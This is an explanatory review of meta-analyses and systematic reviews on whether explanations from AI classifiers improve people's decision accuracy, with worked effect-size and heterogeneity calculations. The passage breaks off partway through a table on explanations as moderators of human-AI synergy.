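# What meta-analyses and systematic reviews find about AI explanations in human-subject studies

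## What the studies compare and how their results are pooled

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing why or how an AI system produced its output. An explanation is the information these methods present with the output, such as highlighted words in a text or a few similar cases. The usual argument for explanations is that people who can see the grounds for a prediction will accept it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Hundreds of experiments with human participants have tested versions of this argument. Their results conflict, so several research teams have combined them in systematic reviews and meta-analyses. In most of the experiments they could combine, a person makes a single choice with advice from a classifier, a system that picks one label from a short list. The averages are therefore weak evidence about systems that write long answers or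 act on their own.

### Three conditions and two questions

In an experiment on online toxicity by Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), a participant reads a social media comment. She sees the AI's prediction, toxic or not, and highlighting on the passage that points towards toxicity. She then decides for herself whether the comment is toxic. Her score is the share of comments she classifies correctly.

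The experiments compare participants who get different amounts of help. In the unaided condition, people decide without any AI output. In the AI-only condition, they see the AI's prediction without an explanation but still make the decision themselves. In the explained-AI condition, they see both the prediction and an explanation. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, sorted the participant groups from nine articles into these conditions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did the same for 27 articles. Both teams excluded experiments in which the same person goes through several conditions, because people learn the task as they go.

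With three conditions, researchers can test whether people decide better with explained AI than with no AI, and whether the explanation adds anything to the prediction alone. These two comparisons can give very different results. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold.

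| Condition | What the participant sees | People | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Photograph | 18 | 46% |
| AI-only | Photograph and prediction | 19 | 68% |
| Explained-AI | Photograph, prediction and explanation | 65 | 74% |

People did 28 percentage points better with explained AI predictions than without AI, but the predictions alone account for 22 of those points. A large gap between explained AI and no AI is therefore poor evidence that explanations work, as Schemmer and colleagues warn. In their sample, 33 comparisons set explained AI against no AI, and only 11 set it against AI predictions without explanations.

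The experiments mostly use three types of explanation. Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that counted for or against the prediction, such as particular words in a hotel review. An example-based explanation shows comparable cases from the data for which the model gives a similar output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output.

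The categories are not clear-cut. Haag groups "anchors" with counterfactuals, although an anchor is the logical opposite, a rule listing the features that keep the prediction the same however the others change. A bare confidence score ("the AI is 80% sure") is harder to classify. Schemmer and colleagues count it as an explanation, while Haag keeps some systems that show a prediction with a confidence score in the AI-only condition. Haag's choice looks better, because a confidence score conveys how sure the system is but not why. The choice matters because the two confidence-score comparisons carry about a fifth of the weight in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis of explained AI against AI-only conditions.

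### One effect size by hand

A six-point gain on food photographs and a six-point gain on toxic comments are hard to compare directly, because people's scores may vary far more on one task than on the other. Hedges' g puts them on a common scale. It is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (SD), with a correction factor J for small samples:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}, \qquad J\approx 1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2-2)-1}$$

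For the food photographs, Schemmer and colleagues enter a mean of 74.0 (SD 12.09) for the 65 people in the explained-AI condition and 68.0 (SD 10.90) for the 19 people in the AI-only condition. Then

$$s_p=\sqrt{\frac{64\times 12.09^2+18\times 10.90^2}{82}}\approx 11.8, \qquad g\approx 0.991\times\frac{6.0}{11.8}\approx 0.50$$

The standard error of g depends mostly on the group sizes:

$$SE\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1n_2}+\frac{g^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}}\approx\sqrt{0.068+0.0015}\approx 0.264$$

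The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.01 to 1.02, which matches the published row. About three quarters of the variance comes from the small AI-only group, so recruiting more people for the explanation group would have narrowed the interval very little.

A g of 0.50 means that the average person with explanations scored half a standard deviation above the average person without them, which is between one and two more correct plates out of 24. If scores follow a normal distribution, that person did better than about 69% of the AI-only group. The interval is compatible with both no effect and an effect twice as large.

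The size of g depends partly on how much scores vary from person to person. In an experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, where people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, scores were 3.9 points lower with explanations, which gives a g of −0.55. That is a larger effect than the six-point gain on the food task, only because the recidivism scores varied less. Some of the variation also comes from the length of the test. With 24 questions, luck alone would scatter the scores of equally able people by about nine points. A longer questionnaire would reduce this scatter and make g larger, even if the explanations helped or hurt people just as much as before.

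Experiments that compare several explained-AI groups with one AI-only group need an adjustment before their results are pooled. The toxicity experiment tested three styles of highlighting, with 80 people each, against a single AI-only group. Entering that group three times would count the same people three times. Cochrane, which sets methods for reviews of health research, forbids this in its conduct standards because it makes the results look more precise than they are. Both meta-analyses instead divide the shared group by the number of comparisons, so each toxicity row lists 27 AI-only participants. This corrects the count, but the three estimates still rely on the same AI-only mean, so if those participants happened to do well, all three estimates fall together. The 11 rows in the analysis by Schemmer and colleagues come from only six articles, so they hold less independent evidence than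 11 separate experiments would.

### From single results to an average

A meta-analysis is at bottom a weighted average. In the simplest version, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe for the same organisation's handbook, the weight of each result is the inverse of its variance:

$$\bar{g}=\frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

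More precise results therefore get more weight. The food experiment gets a weight of about 14. An experiment by Fügener and colleagues, in which 312 people identified dog breeds, gets about 78 and would make up roughly 35% of the average over the 11 rows.

These weights belong to the fixed-effect model. Its usual assumption is that every study estimates one and the same true effect, so that results differ only through chance. This is hard to believe of a collection that runs from insulin doses to dog breeds. The random-effects model assumes instead that the true effect varies from study to study around some mean, usually in a normal distribution, and the pooled estimate is an estimate of that mean. The variance of the true effects is τ² (tau-squared), and it enters every weight:

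$$w_i^{*}=\frac{1}{SE_i^2+\tau^2}$$

To estimate τ², the analyst first measures how far the results scatter around their fixed-effect average:

$$Q=\sum w_i(g_i-\bar{g})^2$$

If chance were the only source of scatter, Q would come out near k − 1, where k is the number of results. For the 11 comparisons of explained AI with AI-only, k − 1 is 10 and Schemmer and colleagues report a Q of 23.24. The excess, suitably scaled, is the estimate:

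$$\tau^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\approx\frac{13.24}{180}\approx 0.074$$

This is the DerSimonian-Laird estimator. It is easy to compute by hand, but Deeks and colleagues cite simulation studies in which other estimators perform better. About two thirds of Q comes from two rows, the recidivism result of −0.55 and a gain of 1.36 from example-based explanations in an insulin-dosing task, where the analysis compares 15 people with 8.

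Adding τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal. The dog-breed experiment drops from about 35% of the total to 16%, and the tiny insulin comparison rises from about 2% to 4%. Across these 11 rows, switching to the random-effects model moves the average from roughly 0.03 to the published 0.07. The shift is small here, but giving small studies more weight is a known hazard if they exaggerate effects, either because their methods are weak or because studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished.

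The opposite mistake is to use a fixed-effect model on results that plainly differ, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* looked at 31 health reviews that did not use random effects and found potentially moderate or large differences between studies in 26 of them. For the 11 rows here, a fixed-effect interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.16, while the published random-effects interval runs from −0.15 to 0.30.

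Even the wider interval is probably slightly too narrow, because the standard calculation treats τ² as known when it is estimated imprecisely from only a few results. Haag applies the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which accounts for this uncertainty. It would widen the interval for the 11 rows from Schemmer and colleagues to about −0.22 to 0.37.

### How much the true effects vary

The most widely quoted measure of disagreement between studies is I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain:

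$$I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}=\frac{13.24}{23.24}\approx 57\%$$

Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide to interpreting I², but its bands overlap, so 57% falls under both "moderate" and "substantial". The 57% is also very uncertain because it is based on so few results, and its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 78%.

A more basic problem is that I² is a proportion and does not measure how much effects vary in absolute terms, although people often read it that way. Suppose that each of the 11 comparisons had used ten times as many participants and that the true effects varied exactly as much as now. Sampling error would shrink, and I² would rise from 57% to about 93%, even though the explanations and tasks were the same. For the same reason, a low I² in a set of small experiments is weak evidence that the true effects are similar.

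The square root of τ² avoids this problem because it is on the same scale as g. Here τ, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, is about 0.27, while their mean is only 0.07. If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, explanations lower accuracy in about four settings out of ten. This proportion is much more informative than I² and can be calculated from the same output.

The prediction interval turns τ into a range for the true effect in a new, comparable study. Deeks and colleagues give a simple version:

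$$M\pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\tau^2+SE(M)^2}$$

M is the pooled mean, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that is a little above 2 for 11 results. The formula combines the spread of the true effects with the uncertainty about their mean. Schemmer and colleagues report a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74. Their multiplier seems to be slightly larger than the one in this formula, which changes each end by about 0.01. On a task where scores vary as they did for the food photographs, the interval would run from 7 points worse to 9 points better.

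The confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.30 is much narrower because it estimates only the average of all such effects. With enough studies, it could shrink almost to a point even if individual effects still varied just as widely. The prediction interval is more useful to someone deciding whether to add explanations to a particular system. However, it relies heavily on the assumption that effects are normally distributed, and it can be misleadingly wide or narrow when there are few studies. Deeks and colleagues still encourage its use when there are about five or more studies, provided that small studies do not show systematically different effects from large ones.

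### Reviews that do not pool, and the trouble with counting

A systematic review sets its question and inclusion criteria in advance, searches for every study that meets them, and reports how it searched and what it excluded. It may also include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results statistically and has demanding requirements for inclusion. Schemmer and colleagues began with 393 articles. They identified 33 that met their criteria for relevance, including some found through citations, but included only nine in the meta-analysis. The others used tasks other than classification, reported something other than mean accuracy, tested the same people in several conditions, or left out numbers that the calculation needs. Haag excluded eight reports only because the researchers never supplied a standard deviation.

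A review that does not pool results can keep all of these. It can also cover outcomes that have no common scale, which is one reason so much of the evidence on trust is in reviews of this kind. But it gives no overall estimate of how large an effect is. Not pooling is sometimes the right choice. Deeks and colleagues point out that an average may mislead when results vary a lot, particularly when they point in opposite directions, as they do here.

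When a review has no average to report, McKenzie and Brennan (2019), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, ask reviewers to tabulate and display each study's results. They call it unacceptable to count how many studies found a significant benefit and how many did not, which is one kind of vote counting. Suppose ten experiments have the group sizes of the food study and all measure a true effect of 0.20. Each has only about a 12% chance of reaching significance, so the likely tally is one success and nine failures, and a reader would conclude that explanations do nothing. Pooling the same ten experiments would typically give an interval of about 0.04 to 0.36, which excludes zero. Adding more experiments of this size would not correct the count, since the share of failures would stay near 88%.

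Applying the method to the 11 real comparisons gives one significant benefit, one significant harm and nine results that are neither. These counts don't show that the nine results range from −0.49 to 0.59, or that some of them come from groups of nine people.

A study's vote can also depend on how its data are analyzed. Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations significantly improved accuracy (p = .02), but the interval that Schemmer and colleagues computed for the same experiment includes zero. The two analyses seem to differ in what they treat as an observation. The published test has 2,014 degrees of freedom (84 people times 24 answers, minus two), so it apparently treats every answer as independent. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so an analysis with one score per person is safer.

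That version is not very solid either. Schemmer and colleagues had to read many measures of spread off published charts, and they seem to have done so for the food row, because its two standard deviations are exactly what error bars of 1.5 and 2.5 points would imply for groups of 65 and 19. If they had read the shorter bar as 1.4 points, g would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the lower limit would have been just above zero and the vote would have flipped.

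The same caution applies to comparing meta-analyses. Haag and Schemmer and colleagues reported similar estimates of how much explanations add to accuracy beyond the AI's prediction, 0.09 and 0.07 respectively, but only Haag's was statistically significant.

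## Effects of explanations on decision accuracy

### One experiment with all three conditions

Only six of the 27 reports in Haag's meta-analysis compare all three conditions: people working unaided, people with AI help but no explanations, and people with both AI help and explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) reported one of the six in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and placed 50 in each of six groups, one for each combination of the three conditions and two tasks.

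In the income task, participants read a profile from US census data, listing facts such as education, occupation and weekly hours, and judged whether the person earned more than a fixed amount. In the reoffending task, they read a short profile of a criminal defendant and judged whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Each of the two possible answers was correct in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. Participants did ten practice cases and then 50 that counted. They learned after every decision whether they had been right. Everyone received four dollars.

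The AI-only groups saw a classifier's prediction with each profile, and the explained-AI groups also saw an anchor rule for the prediction. Alufaisan and colleagues drew a new random set of cases for each person, so the classifier's accuracy varied slightly between people. It averaged 84% on income and 69% on reoffending.

| Task | Unaided | AI-only | Explained-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
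| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

Alufaisan and colleagues report only the 63.7% mean as a number and show the other means in a chart. The other values in the table are those Schemmer and colleagues later used in their meta-analysis.

On the income task, people given AI predictions with explanations scored nine points higher than unaided people (p < 0.001). Six of the nine points came from the prediction, and the other three could be chance (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that saw only the prediction, concluding that explanations improve decisions would have been "a reasonable but flawed inference."

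The experiment still does not rule out a benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues argue that low statistical power does not explain the result, but they chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. For the income task, Schemmer and colleagues calculated an interval from a g of −0.11 to 0.68, or roughly from one point worse to seven points better. With 50 people per group, the experiment could easily miss a real gain of two or three points.

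On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference. The classifier was only about five points more accurate than unaided people, so following it could not help much. Across both tasks, the AI's accuracy predicted people's accuracy far better than the presence of an explanation did. Explanations did not noticeably slow people down, which could mean that the rules were quick to read or that many participants ignored them.

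### The pooled results

Schemmer and colleagues found their nine articles by searching one database, Scopus, in February 2022 and following citations from the relevant results. Haag searched three databases and screened 786 records, then checked another 223 reports found through citations. Haag included 27 reports, which contain 33 studies. Seventeen of the reports came from citations, probably because the database search required a word for a particular kind of explanation, such as "counterfactual", and many experimenters don't use these words in their abstracts.

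| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained AI against unaided** | | |
| Hedges' g (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Comparisons (reports) | 33 (7) | 38 (10) |
| Participants | 5,083 | 4,589 |
| **Explained AI against AI-only** | | |
| Hedges' g (95% interval) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Comparisons (reports) | 11 (6) | 68 (23) |
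| Participants | 999 | 7,706 |

The two estimates against unaided people are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they come largely from the same experiments. Six of the ten reports behind Haag's estimate of 0.52 were also among the seven behind the earlier estimate of 0.59. Across the full meta-analyses, eight of the nine articles in the first also appear in the second. The exception is the dog-breed experiment, which tested only confidence scores. Haag also took summary statistics from Schemmer and colleagues where a study lacked an exact standard deviation, so a misread chart in the first analysis may have affected the second.

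The comparison with AI-only groups draws on much more new evidence, since only five of Haag's 23 reports for it contributed to the earlier estimate. The average barely changed, but the interval shrank to a third of its former width. An intermediate version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 articles and estimated the effect at 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Haag concluded then that explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy beyond that of the AI's prediction, and in 2026 that they improve it slightly. The estimate was the same both times, but the 2026 interval just excludes zero.

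With a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical of these experiments, a g of 0.09 would be a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6 points. On a test of 50 cases, the average person would get about half an answer more right. Haag's 0.52 would be a gain of about five points.

The effects of explanations vary too much for anyone to count on a gain of 0.9 points, though a gain that size might be worth having in a system that supports a million decisions a year. The I² of 50% and the width of Haag's confidence interval imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Explanations would then lower accuracy in roughly a third of settings. For a new, comparable system, the prediction interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, or from three points worse to five points better.

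### What a gain over unaided people shows

"XAI improves performance" accurately describes the first comparison. Schemmer and colleagues report in their abstract that XAI had a positive impact on users' performance, then add two sentences later that explanations had no effect compared with AI predictions alone. The first finding is easier to quote. Haag introduces their study as reporting an overall positive effect and mentions the lack of benefit over AI-only support much later, in the discussion.

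The gain over unaided people includes any gain from the prediction itself. If a developer had added a meaningless explanation to the classifier in the income task and people had ignored it, they would presumably have scored about 70%, as the AI-only group did. The developer could then have reported a six-point improvement from "explainable AI" over unaided people. As long as the prediction is good, this comparison cannot show whether the explanation is useful.

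Comparing people who saw explanations only with unaided people can also make explanations look harmful. In the toxicity experiment, unaided people classified 54.4% of comments correctly, people with only the AI's prediction 52.5%, and people with highlighting between 51.8% and 52.6%. The explanations probably had little to do with the drop, because nearly all of it also appeared in the prediction-only group.

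Most of the comparisons behind the 0.59 result cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Of the 33 comparisons, 26 come from three articles in which no group saw a prediction without an explanation, and 23 of those 26 come from two of the articles, by Bansal and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. The result is therefore good evidence that AI assistance raised accuracy in these experiments, but it shows almost nothing about whether the explanations contributed.

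Subtracting Haag's two averages suggests that the prediction accounts for about 0.43 of the 0.52 gain, or more than four fifths. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies, but it fits the individual experiments that have all three conditions. The prediction accounted for two thirds of the gain on the income task and nearly four fifths on the food photographs.

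Comparing real explanations with fake ones would be a fairer test of whether their content helps. At least two experiments in Haag's sample did this by giving some participants randomly generated explanations. Wang and Ding had people predict product sales, and Papenmeier and colleagues had them identify offensive tweets. Haag left these groups out to keep the studies comparable, which is reasonable for the question he asked. As a result, even the AI-only comparison doesn't show whether any benefit comes from the content of an explanation or just from having one on the screen.

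### What the inclusion rules leave out

Haag identified 235 reports that tested a relevant type of explanation on people and measured their performance. He excluded 208 of them.

| Reason for exclusion | Reports |
|---|---|
| No unaided or AI-only group | 82 |
| Unsuitable design, such as the same people in several conditions | 47 |
| No objective score for yes-or-no decisions | 37 |
| No explanation during the task | 19 |
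| People had to predict the model's output | 15 |
| No standard deviation available | 8 |

Excluding the 82 reports without a comparison group does not matter here, because experiments that only compare explanations with each other cannot show whether explanations help. The next two exclusions do remove relevant evidence.

In a within-subject design, each person decides some cases with explanations and others without. This removes the differences in ability between people, which are the main source of noise in the other experiments, so a small group can give a precise result. Both teams excluded such experiments because of learning effects, which are partly avoidable. If half of the participants start with explanations and half without, practice raises both averages equally. But if an explanation teaches people something about the task, they still know it when the explanation is gone, and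 the experiment will understate the benefit. Excluding these studies avoids that bias but gives up some of the most precise evidence on a very small effect.

Both meta-analyses also include only tasks where people choose between fixed options, not tasks where they estimate a quantity. This excludes one of Haag's own experiments, on whether AI support reduces anchoring bias, from his meta-analysis. The restriction could matter because someone estimating a price can move part of the way towards the AI's advice, while someone choosing between two labels can only accept or reject it. An explanation might affect how far people move their estimates without changing any yes-or-no decision.

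The rule about timing excludes experiments in which people see explanations only after they have decided, to help them with later cases. Haag's average therefore estimates how much an explanation helps with the current case, and it leaves out most of the value of explanations if they are mainly useful for teaching.

The meta-analyses also choose which data to use from within each study, and these choices are less visible. Liu and colleagues tested people on cases that resembled the AI's training data and on cases that did not, and both meta-analyses use only the cases that resembled it. Haag includes only the high- and medium-accuracy systems from the experiment on offensive tweets. These choices make the studies more alike, but they also remove situations in which the AI makes many mistakes, and helping people catch mistakes is usually considered one of the main purposes of explanations.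 The averages therefore apply to fairly competent systems on familiar kinds of cases. Explanations could be more useful when the AI is unreliable, or more harmful if they make bad advice persuasive, and the pooled results are poor evidence either way.

### Whether the small gain is secure

Haag's lower limit of 0.01 is so close to zero that small changes in the analysis could push it below. In the first of two checks, he removed one result at a time and recalculated the average, which stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 (0.47 and 0.55 for the comparison with unaided people). Doing the same with the 11 results from Schemmer and colleagues gives averages from about 0.01 to 0.14, so the average from Haag's larger collection is clearly more stable.

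This is a weak test with 68 results, because hardly any single result could shift the average much. Removing all the results from one research team at once would be a stricter test. For example, three of the reports come from overlapping teams that had people judge whether mushrooms were edible.

In the second check, Haag removed the five most extreme results. The average rose slightly to 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, and I² fell from 50% to 15%. He infers that a few unusual conditions cause most of the disagreement between studies. The evidence for this is weak, because about three of 68 results should be that extreme by chance, and removing the most extreme values makes any set of results look more consistent. The original I² is a better guide to how much the effects differ.

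#### Results that are not independent

A more serious problem is that the 68 results come from only 29 studies in 23 reports. Wang and Yin, for instance, tested four explanation methods on two tasks. Within each task, the groups that received explanations had the same AI system, cases and kind of participant, and were compared with the same AI-only group.

Dividing the AI-only group among the comparisons handles the last of these quite well, and when groups are equal in size, it gives the average effect exactly the right precision. In the toxicity experiment, three groups of 80 share one AI-only group of 80. On the scale of g, the sampling variance of their average effect is about 1/240 + 1/80, or 0.017. If the analyst splits the AI-only group into thirds and treats the three comparisons as independent, each has a variance of 1/80 + 3/80, and the variance of their average is also 0.017.

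It does nothing about similarity in the true effects. If highlighting is useless for judging toxicity, it is probably useless in all three styles, so testing three styles gives less information than testing three unrelated systems. The random-effects model ignores this and treats each style as a fresh draw from all possible effects. For m results from one study, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between any two, the variance of their average is

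$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

Treating the results as independent assumes that ρ is zero. Haag includes 68 results from 29 studies, or about 2.3 per study. Since I² is 50%, about half of σ² is variation in the true effects, so ρ is about half of the correlation between true effects in the same study. If that correlation is 0.5, the standard error grows by about 15% and the interval for the average becomes roughly 0.00 to 0.17. If all explanations in a study have the same true effect, the interval becomes −0.01 to 0.18.

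This rough calculation assumes that every study contributes the same number of results and ignores similarities between studies by the same team. Correcting either simplification would widen the interval further. The true correlation is unknown, but the 11 results from Schemmer and colleagues suggest that it could be high. The three toxicity results lie within 0.10 of each other and both insulin results are strongly positive, while the full set spans 1.9. Some of this similarity comes from the shared AI-only groups. A multilevel model, which estimates variation within and between studies separately, would account for this correlation better than dividing groups.

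#### What the AI-only groups saw

If confidence scores help people, they raised accuracy in the AI-only groups that saw them, and Haag's average understates how much explanations add to a bare prediction. Bansal and colleagues compared confidence scores with AI-generated explanations in experiments where people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. With confidence scores, people got 89.0% of beer reviews and 90.5% of book reviews right. With explanations, they scored about a point lower on beer reviews and about a point higher on book reviews.

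The bias is probably small, because confidence scores seem to have little effect on accuracy. In the dog-breed experiment, participants were 80.1% accurate with confidence scores and 79.9% accurate without them. In an income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was 69.8% with the scores and 70.0% without them. The income experiment was tiny, so the dog-breed result is the main evidence.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues has another weakness as a source for these averages. Haag notes that the people who saw explanations and the AI-only group took part in different studies, so any difference between the two samples would look like an effect of explanations.

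#### One doubtful number

The largest negative effect in the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues is −0.55, from the reoffending task, with an interval that excludes zero. But Alufaisan and colleagues report in their preprint that no two conditions on this task differed significantly, with all p-values above 0.75. Their method explains part of the discrepancy, because they corrected for multiple comparisons and used a measure of spread from all six groups. Even with this method, though, a gap of 3.9 points should give a p-value between 0.1 and 0.35, depending on how many comparisons the correction covers. At least one of the two means was probably misread from the chart, unless the data changed between the preprint and the published paper.

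Without this row, the average of the remaining ten results is about 0.14 instead of 0.07, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.34. This one questionable number therefore shifts the average by about as much as the original estimate itself. The same number may also be in Haag's analysis, but there it would be one of 68 and would barely change the average.

The remaining doubts are mostly reasons to expect a smaller effect. When Haag drops the studies with the highest risk of bias, his average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. It is therefore unclear whether explanations raise accuracy at all on average, and a small gain is at most somewhat more likely than not. The upper limit is more certain, because even the widest interval for Haag's data stays below 0.2. An average gain of more than two percentage points is thus unlikely in the kinds of experiments he pooled.

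### Medical decisions and automated systems

These results provide little evidence about how explanations affect doctors. Haag's sample includes an insulin-dosing task and two neurology studies by Gombolay and colleagues, only one of which used participants with a medical background. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy in the neurology studies. The rule against within-subject designs especially limits the evidence on doctors, because specialists are hard to recruit and researchers often have the same doctors judge cases with and without help.

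Researchers have asked a similar question about a wider range of automated systems by studying transparency, which is design that lets people see into a system, for example by showing what it is doing and why. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies of transparency's effect on task performance and could not conclude that it improves performance on average. This literature is useful as separate evidence because it developed largely around operators who supervise machines and probably shares few experiments with the two meta-analyses of classifiers. But performance in such work can mean speed or fault handling as well as correct choices. Ten studies are also too few to rule out a gain as small as the one Haag found, so the result is compatible with both his estimate and no effect.

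## Whether explanations help people and AI outperform either alone

The comparisons so far have been between groups of people, so they don't show whether a person with explained AI does better than the AI system would on its own. If the pair outperforms both the unaided person and the AI working alone, the result is called synergy. "Working alone" means that nobody accepts or overrules the AI's answers, whereas in the AI-only condition a person still decides.

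### Three benchmarks on one task

The income task of Alufaisan and colleagues provides every score needed to compare the benchmarks.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person unaided | 64% |
| Person with the AI's prediction | 70% |
| Person with prediction and explanation | 73% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |

People who saw explanations did clearly better than unaided people and may have done better than those who saw only the prediction, but they scored 11 points lower than the classifier. A developer could truthfully report that AI with explanations improved people's decisions, even though the classifier did better on its own.

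To beat the classifier, a person has to overrule it at the right moments. Let q be the share of cases that she would get right and the classifier gets wrong, and p the share where she would be wrong and the classifier is right. If she always chooses between her own answer and the classifier's, then

$$\text{accuracy of the pair}-\text{accuracy of the AI}=o_q\,q-o_p\,p$$

where o_q and o_p are the rates at which she overrules the classifier in the two kinds of case. If the two make their mistakes independently, q is 0.64 × 0.16, or about 10% of cases, and p is 0.36 × 0.84, or about 30%. When they disagree, she therefore has to be three times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one just to match the classifier. With perfect choices she would reach 94%.

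An explanation that only persuades people to follow the classifier more often moves their scores towards the classifier's 84% and no further. That is enough for a large gain over unaided people, but synergy requires the explanation to help people tell the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers.

### The pooled shortfall

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools experiments that report how well people perform alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The preregistered review covers work published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search returned 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified contain 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. More than half of the effect sizes come from designs that test the same people in several conditions. Haag excluded such designs, as did Schemmer and colleagues.

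On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Unlike Haag's, the statistical model allows effects from the same experiment to resemble each other. Leaving out any one paper changes neither conclusion.

The −0.23 is approximate for two reasons. First, each experiment's baseline is the higher of two scores, the person's alone or the AI's alone. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck, which makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Second, the two averages are not quite on the same scale. A classifier that answers the same questions for everyone has no variation between participants, so by the formulas in the supplement, the same gap in accuracy would give a larger g in a comparison with the AI than in one with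 people.

The variation between results matters more than either problem, because it makes the average a poor guide to any particular system. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, about four settings in ten would show synergy, and the prediction interval would run from about −2.4 to 1.9. Similarly, the pair beat both the person and the AI in 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks.

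The overall average also comes mostly from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number. These tasks account for 336 of the 370 effect sizes, and their average effect was −0.27. The other 34 effect sizes come from tasks such as writing, and their average was 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The search ended in June 2023, so the result is very limited evidence about working with current language models.

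Whether the shortfall matters depends on whether the AI could do the job alone. Where the law or safety requires a human decision, the combination should be compared with the person alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Average accuracy can also fail to reflect why a person is kept involved. A reviewer objects in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the meta-analysis that algorithms can already beat people on average at bail decisions and radiology, and that people stay involved because of rare, serious errors.

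A person working with an AI can make more mistakes than the AI alone but do less harm. Suppose the AI makes five mistakes in 100 cases, one of them 50 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, while the person and AI together make seven ordinary ones. The AI alone does 54 units of harm, and the pair does 7. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that researchers should account for how harmful different errors are. But many of the experiments they pooled report only overall accuracy, so their meta-analysis cannot show how often a person prevents a very harmful mistake while adding a few small ones.

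### Who is better alone

The average shortfall combines two opposite results. In the 249 effect sizes where the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). In the 121 where people were better alone, the pair did better than people by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both patterns with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

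| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. In the bird task, people with AI help were 17 points more accurate than the AI alone and nine points more accurate than people without help.

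Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a simpler explanation doesn't require this skill. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person makes the final decision, so a person who ignores the AI scores the same as she would unaided. On the bird images, that score already matches the better of the two working alone, so a few well-chosen changes to her answers are enough for synergy. On the hotel reviews, it is 18 points below the AI's score. The pooled results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

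The comparison by relative performance was not preregistered, but the difference is a full unit of g, far too large to be due to chance. The difference also matters for how long the results will hold. A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour expected that, as AI systems improve, combinations of people and AI will rarely beat the better of the two on average performance.

Some designs avoid the problem by not asking the person to decide when to overrule the AI. Hemmer and colleagues built an image classifier that also estimates how well a person would do on each image. It classifies the images where its own estimated performance is better and passes the others to the person. Together they reached 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The approach is promising, but only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average effect of 0.22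 has an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

### Explanations and confidence scores as moderators

If explanations helped people overrule the AI at the right moments, people and AI together should come closer to outperforming either alone in experiments that include explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this, and also tested whether displaying the AI's confidence had the same effect.

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) |
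|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
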